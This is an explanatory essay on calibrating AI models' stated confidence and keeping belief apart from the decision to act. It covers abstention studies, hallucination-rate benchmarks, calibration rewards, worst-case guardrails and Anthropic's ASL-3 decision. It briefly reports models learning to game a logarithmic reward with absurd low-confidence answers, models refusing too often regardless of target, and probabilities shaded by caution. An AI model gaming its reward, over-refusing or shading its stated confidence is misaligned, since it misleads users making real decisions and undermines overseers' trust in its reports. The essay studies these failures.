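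Kumaran also studied the internal activity of Google's Gemma 4. A simple statistical model trained on that activity just after Gemma had answered, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. The same method predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The activity that distinguished the two decisions was almost unrelated to the activity that distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

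The last experiment used *steering*, which changes that activity directly. Kumaran took the average difference in internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and removed the part it shared with the internal answer probability. Pushing the model's activity in the low-confidence direction during the second stage made it withhold more answers. Pushing the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already withheld only about 15% of answers. So a pattern tied specifically to stated confidence can change what the model does. The result doesn't show that stating the number causes the decision, and Kumaran could run this version on only one model.

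These models were able to abstain, withholding between 4% and 83% of their answers depending on the model, questions and instructions. They withheld fewer when Kumaran removed a cautionary sentence from the instructions. A plain warning may influence a model more than the size of a penalty does, and making the decision a separate step may help.

### What an honest credence would be

If a model's stated confidence partly tracks its readiness to commit to an answer, that confidence is closer to what Cohen called acceptance than to belief. Someone who asks whether two medicines interact wants to know how likely an interaction is, but may instead learn how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

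Caution could then affect a model's stated probabilities even if nobody trained it to shade them. Suppose safety training makes a model more reluctant to commit to the claim that a combination of medicines is safe. Its stated confidence in that claim might fall from 98% to 85%, although its evidence is the same. This is speculation, since Kumaran used general knowledge and academic questions and didn't vary the harm from a mistake. Stated confidence stayed flat in RiskEval, which is some evidence against this effect, at least for penalties that a model reads in its instructions.

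A developer could recalibrate the stated probabilities against a record of outcomes, but if they barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, most of the corrected numbers would be close to the model's overall accuracy. For some models, the internal probability of the answer is a better starting point. For reasoning models it often isn't, because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than the internal probability in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two.

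Pal and colleagues suggest judging methods of measuring confidence partly by how well they match a model's actions. Kumaran's results are a reason not to rely on that alone, because a measure of confidence can predict a model's actions very well but be a poor guide to whether the model is right. Whether the model is right matters more to a user who has to make their own decision. An honest credence should at least match observed frequencies, distinguish likely claims from unlikely ones, and stay the same when only the consequences change.

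### How often current models guess

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. The best regular evidence on newer models comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose *AA-Omniscience* test asks each model 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one on difficult questions.

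The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't get the answer right. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its rate is 24/40, or 60%.

According to the same article, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, compared with 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, had a rate of 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%. GPT-6 Astra therefore declined about half of the questions it didn't answer correctly, whereas most models in RiskEval answered nearly everything.

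The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it either got wrong or declined, not out of all those it answered. The test's main score adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals. On one 2026 leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a score of 43. It must therefore have been wrong on about 24% of questions and declined about 9%, a hallucination rate of roughly 73%. A weaker model that got 20% right, 30% wrong and declined the rest would have a lower rate, 37.5%, but would mislead its users more often. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on that leaderboard, 1%.

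A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is ignoring its own uncertainty, either. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, λ is 1 and the threshold for answering is 50%. A well-calibrated model that was 60% sure of every answer should then attempt every question. It would get about 40% of them wrong and decline none, so its hallucination rate would be 100%. A tester would also need the model's confidence in each answer to distinguish it from a reckless model.

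The fall from 92% to 51% shows that a developer can greatly change the rate of guessing from one model to the next. It doesn't show whether either model would guess less if mistakes carried a larger penalty. A tester could find out by repeating the questions with penalties of 10 and 100 and asking for a probability each time.

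## Building caution into the action

A cautious system that keeps belief and decision apart needs a credence, a stated loss or threshold, an action, and a record of all three. For the person asking about two medicines, the credence is 2%. A missed interaction is 99 times as bad as a wasted call, so the threshold is 1%, and the action is to advise calling a pharmacist. A good answer might be:

"There's about a 2% chance of a dangerous interaction, so you'd probably be fine taking both. I'd still suggest calling a pharmacist first, as I would for any risk above about 1%, because the call takes ten minutes and an interaction could put you in hospital. I'd want to know if you can't reach a pharmacist, or if going without the second medicine would be risky, because that could change my advice, though not the 2% estimate."

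The system explains that its advice is stricter than a 2% risk might seem to warrant because one mistake is much worse than the other. Someone who weighs the mistakes differently can keep the 2% and change the threshold. The system also stores the evidence it used, the losses it assumed and the advice it gave, so if the patient ends up in hospital, an investigator can see whether the estimate was too low or the patient never made the call.

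### Training the credence

The calibration reward that MIT's article described comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. During training, the model answers a question and states its confidence q in the answer. It earns one point if the answer is correct and nothing if it is wrong, minus the Brier score of its confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

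p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The model does best when q equals p, as with an ordinary Brier score. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper scoring rule has that second property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, a model with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could raise that to about zero by giving an absurd answer with near-zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that models sometimes learn to do this on real datasets. The Brier version avoids this problem as long as the Brier penalty carries no more weight than the point for a correct answer.

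The table gives the results that Damani and colleagues report. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | Error, ordinary reward | Error, calibration reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained and tested on HotpotQA (questions about supplied texts) | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trained and tested on mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
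| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Simply telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. But anyone who wants to use such a model on unfamiliar subjects should be cautious, because the average gap of 21 points in the bottom row is larger than the difference between 2% and 20%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the reward as the right incentive and not a guarantee, so developers still have to check calibration on new data.

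Later researchers disagree about how much training for calibration reduces performance. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that existing methods of training accuracy and calibration together noticeably reduce performance. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no loss. Across eight benchmarks, the calibration reward changed accuracy from 58.2% to 57.4% in a small model and from 64.0% to 64.2% in a larger one.

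A developer could also reintroduce bias through the reward. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that are strictly proper but punish errors in one direction more heavily. Under one of them, a model with a true 50% chance of being right loses 0.055 by stating 70% and only 0.032 by stating 30%. A perfectly trained model would still state 50%, but real training is imperfect, and in their experiments models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. If the answer is "these medicines are safe together", understating its probability in this way is shading, even though the developer could truthfully say that the scoring rule was proper.

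### Training the decision to answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model how sure it needs to be before it answers. The scoring is the same as in RiskEval, but the instructions also state a target t, the confidence above which answering raises the expected score. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) A tester can then raise the target and check whether the model answers less often and makes fewer mistakes when it does.

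Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried without success to train a model this way, giving it a random target with each question. The model refused about as often whatever the target was, and too often even when it was zero.

They had more success when the model stated a confidence q and a separate rule compared it with the target t. To train the confidence, they rescaled the reward so that a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 2t − 1. They then averaged this reward over all targets from 0 to 100%. If the model states a confidence of q, it answers at every target below q and refuses at every target above it. The average reward is 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training a model to state an honest confidence therefore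 prepares it for any target a user might set.

He and his colleagues worked out why the direct method had failed. The training algorithm has the model attempt each question several times, then scores each attempt relative to the others and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. If half the attempts are right and half are wrong, the scores are +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. As a result, the size of the penalty had little effect on the model.

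After they removed the division, the most demanding targets dominated training, because a target of 99% carries a penalty of 99 points for a wrong answer. So they gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets during training, which doesn't change the threshold for answering. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their small model's refusal rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

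This is progress, though 81% is still short of 90%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model missed its targets by an average of 38 percentage points, hardly better than the 39 points for a model with ordinary training. It refused more often, but most of the answers it gave were still wrong.

He and colleagues also compared their method with applying an external cut-off to the model's stated confidence. On a score that weighs right and wrong answers according to the target, the external cut-off did better with the small model (0.235 against 0.214) and worse with the larger one (0.236 against 0.261). An external rule also improved the scores of most models in RiskEval. The external cut-off is more useful when a system's decisions have to be explained, because the stated confidence is available to inspect. With a bare refusal, no one can tell whether the model's credence was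 low or it misapplied the threshold.

The stated probabilities have to be precise enough for the decision, however. The model that He and colleagues trained with the calibration reward stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points. That is adequate for deciding whether to answer a quiz question but too coarse for the medicines, where the threshold is 1% and the model would have to choose between 0% and 10%.

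### A guardrail for plausible worst cases

An agent that acts by itself may need more protection than a threshold on its credence, because a credence averages over theories that disagree about the danger. The average could be low even if the correct theory predicts harm. Acting on the highest estimate of harm from any theory would avoid this, but a single implausible theory could then block every action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a guardrail that considers only theories that are plausible enough on the evidence.

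Suppose the model has three theories about the two medicines.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The published studies are right | 90% | 0.5% |
| They missed a moderate risk | 9% | 10% |
| They missed a severe risk | 1% | 65% |

The credence is the weighted average, 2%. The guardrail goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total of probabilities, including its own. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the kept theories, and the guardrail blocks the action if the bound is above a limit C. With α at 5%, it keeps the top two theories and the bound is 10%. With α at 0.5%, it keeps all three and the bound is 65%. With α at 20%, it keeps only the top one and the bound is 0.5%, which is less cautious than the 2% credence.

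Bengio and colleagues prove that if the true theory is on the list with a prior probability P, and α is less than δ × P, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound never falls below the chance of harm under the true theory. If the true theory has a prior of 1%, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.05%. At that setting, the bound also covers some very improbable theories. The guarantee does not apply if nobody has thought of the true theory.

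The bound is a margin, so the system shouldn't report it as its credence. It rises from 10% to 65% when a developer changes α, even though the evidence about the medicines stays the same. With α at 5%, the same method gives a bound of 99.5% for the opposite claim, that the medicines don't interact. The two bounds add up to 109.5%, but credences in a claim and its opposite should add up to 100%. A system can honestly say "2%, or 10% on the worst theory I take seriously". The developer can publish α and C, much as insurers disclose the confidence level behind their margins.

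It isn't clear that the bound works better than a lower threshold on the ordinary credence. Bengio and colleagues tested both in a simulated game with ten possible actions, where an agent sought high rewards but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. They ran 10,000 rounds of up to 25 moves. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely blew up but collected little reward. With α near one, explosions were frequent. In between, the guardrail performed much like one that compared the ordinary credence with C, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The guardrail using the ordinary credence had no explosions when C was low enough.

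In that game, the agent had an exact list of theories and their correct probabilities. The bound might be more useful to a system with inaccurate probabilities, but such a system would also be worse at judging which theories are plausible. The researchers list this kind of approximation error as an unsolved problem, along with finding the cautious theory quickly enough to be useful.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put belief and decision in separate components. In their proposed "Scientist AI", a predictor estimates probabilities, and other code decides what to release or do. Developers never reward the predictor for what happens after it makes a prediction. LawZero, the research organisation behind the proposal, expects the system to evaluate the actions of other AI systems and block harmful ones. The paper sets out requirements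 and a conditional safety proof, but the design still needs to be tested.

### Whose losses count

All these methods need someone to say how bad each mistake is. Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary target as long as the instructions state it. Such a target is good enough for a benchmark, since every model faces the same rule, but it is less satisfactory for a patient, because a mistake may do more or less harm than the target assumes.

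A reasonable starting point is to let users weigh the losses that fall on themselves, and have the developer publish a default for users who don't give their own weights. Users shouldn't be able to discount harm to other people. The visitor with a mild fever has a 10% chance of being infectious. Suppose missing the visit is a loss of 3, and the visitor puts the loss from going while infectious at 7. The threshold for staying home is then 3/(3 + 7), or 30%, so the visitor would go. If harm to the nursing home's residents adds 140, the threshold falls to 3/(3 + 7 + 140), or 2%, and the visitor should stay home.

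The visitor may think 140 is far too high, and could be right, but that is a disagreement about how much the residents' safety matters rather than about a medical estimate. If the disagreement is serious, a regulator or the nursing home is better placed to settle it than a chatbot.

A developer may fear a lawsuit from one injured patient more than a thousand needless phone calls, because other people make the calls. If it adds its legal risk to M, the threshold falls and users make more needless calls. This might be defensible, but the developer should list its legal risk separately from the harm to patients so that users can object.

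When the system only advises, the user can ignore any threshold. The system still controls what it puts first, how clearly it explains the number and whether it helps with the next step, such as by looking up the pharmacist's telephone number. In the road-salting experiments, giving people both advice and an honest percentage helped, but many still ignored modest risks. A developer who finds the same with medicines can make the advice more prominent and measure whether more people call the pharmacist.

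### When the number is dangerous to give

Suppose a user asks how likely a particular attack on a hospital's computers is to succeed, and the system's credence is 70%. Answering "5%" might discourage an attacker. But the hospital's own security team could ask the same question, and the false 5% would give them a reason not to fix the weakness. If the system declines to answer, the attacker gets no help and the security team knows it still needs an answer.

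The Scientist AI design lets the system withhold a prediction but not falsify it. Its guardrail estimates the odds of a specified harm with and without the prediction's release. If releasing the prediction would raise the log-odds of that harm too much, the system outputs "noprediction" instead of the number. Bengio and colleagues want people to decide what counts as harm, with explicit, audited criteria for every such choice made outside the predictor.

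Their limit on log-odds doesn't reflect losses the way an action threshold does. A rise from 1 in a million to 3 in a million triples the odds, and so does a rise from 10% to 25%, so the limit treats the two alike unless the designers set a floor that excludes very small probabilities. If the harm is equally bad in both cases, the second rise adds about 75,000 times as much expected harm.

If the system declines to answer only when it thinks an attack would probably work, a refusal can also reveal that belief to an attacker. The system can avoid this by declining every question of that type, whatever its credence, though it will then turn away some harmless requests.

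Silence isn't always safe, either. Bengio and colleagues restrict their analysis to situations where withholding is the conservative choice, and say that other situations need their own analysis. One example is when someone has already taken both medicines and now has chest pain. The system might reasonably leave out a percentage, but it has to tell them to get emergency help.

A system can honestly choose between forecasts based on their consequences in one case, when each would be accurate once published. Suppose a widely trusted system forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it publishes 60%, enough of them panic to make the chance 60%. The Scientist AI design lets the outer code choose the safer forecast under its audited criteria. This does not support shading, because a forecast of 20% that left the real chance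 at 5% would not be an option.

### Stronger safeguards without a finding of danger

Developers face the same choice when they describe their own models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the May 2025 decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than earlier models. These were meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or from stealing the model. They included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers in real time, more than 100 security controls, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems.

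Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model was capable enough to need these protections. Its policy required them if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. The policy also let the company use a higher standard when it was not sure that one was needed. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

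Announcing that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold would have amounted to shading. It would have justified the same safeguards, but anyone comparing the model with later ones would have started from a false claim, and relaxing the safeguards later would have looked like dropping protection against a known danger. Keeping the finding separate from the decision avoided both problems. The separation was incomplete, though, because "not yet determined" isn't a probability. Readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic thought the chance was 5% or 50%, or how low it would have to be for Anthropic to forgo the extra safeguards. Anthropic also acknowledged that the safeguards might occasionally block legitimate requests.

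### Testing each part

A tester can check a model's credences by comparing its stated probabilities with outcomes it hasn't seen. If 1,000 pairs of medicines each have a 2% chance of interacting, chance alone will usually produce between 11 and 29 interactions, so the tester can easily catch a model that states 20% for these pairs but not one that states 2.5%. The tester should also check dangers separately from harmless events, because a model that inflates only the probabilities of dangers can look well calibrated overall.

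Successful precautions can distort this record. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 pairs of medicines a 20% chance of interacting, and pharmacists prevent 15 of the 20 interactions. Only five patients are harmed, so the model seems to have shaded its estimate up from 5% to 20%. The stated probability must be the chance of an interaction if the person takes both medicines without checking, and testing it requires data on people who did so.

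To check the threshold, the tester keeps the evidence the same and varies the losses. At a credence of 2%, the system should recommend calling the pharmacist if a missed interaction is 60 times as bad as a wasted call, since the threshold is then 1.6%. It shouldn't recommend calling if a missed interaction is only 40 times as bad, since the threshold is then 2.4%. The stated probability should be 2% in both cases.

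| Fault | Comparing probabilities with outcomes | Varying the losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model inflates every danger by the same factor | Finds it | Misses it, because the number stays the same |
| The model raises its number when more is at stake | May miss it if the test uses only one level of stakes | Finds it |
| The model ignores the losses when it acts | Misses it | Finds it, because the action never changes |

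The faults need different repairs, because recalibrating a model's probabilities won't make it take account of the losses.
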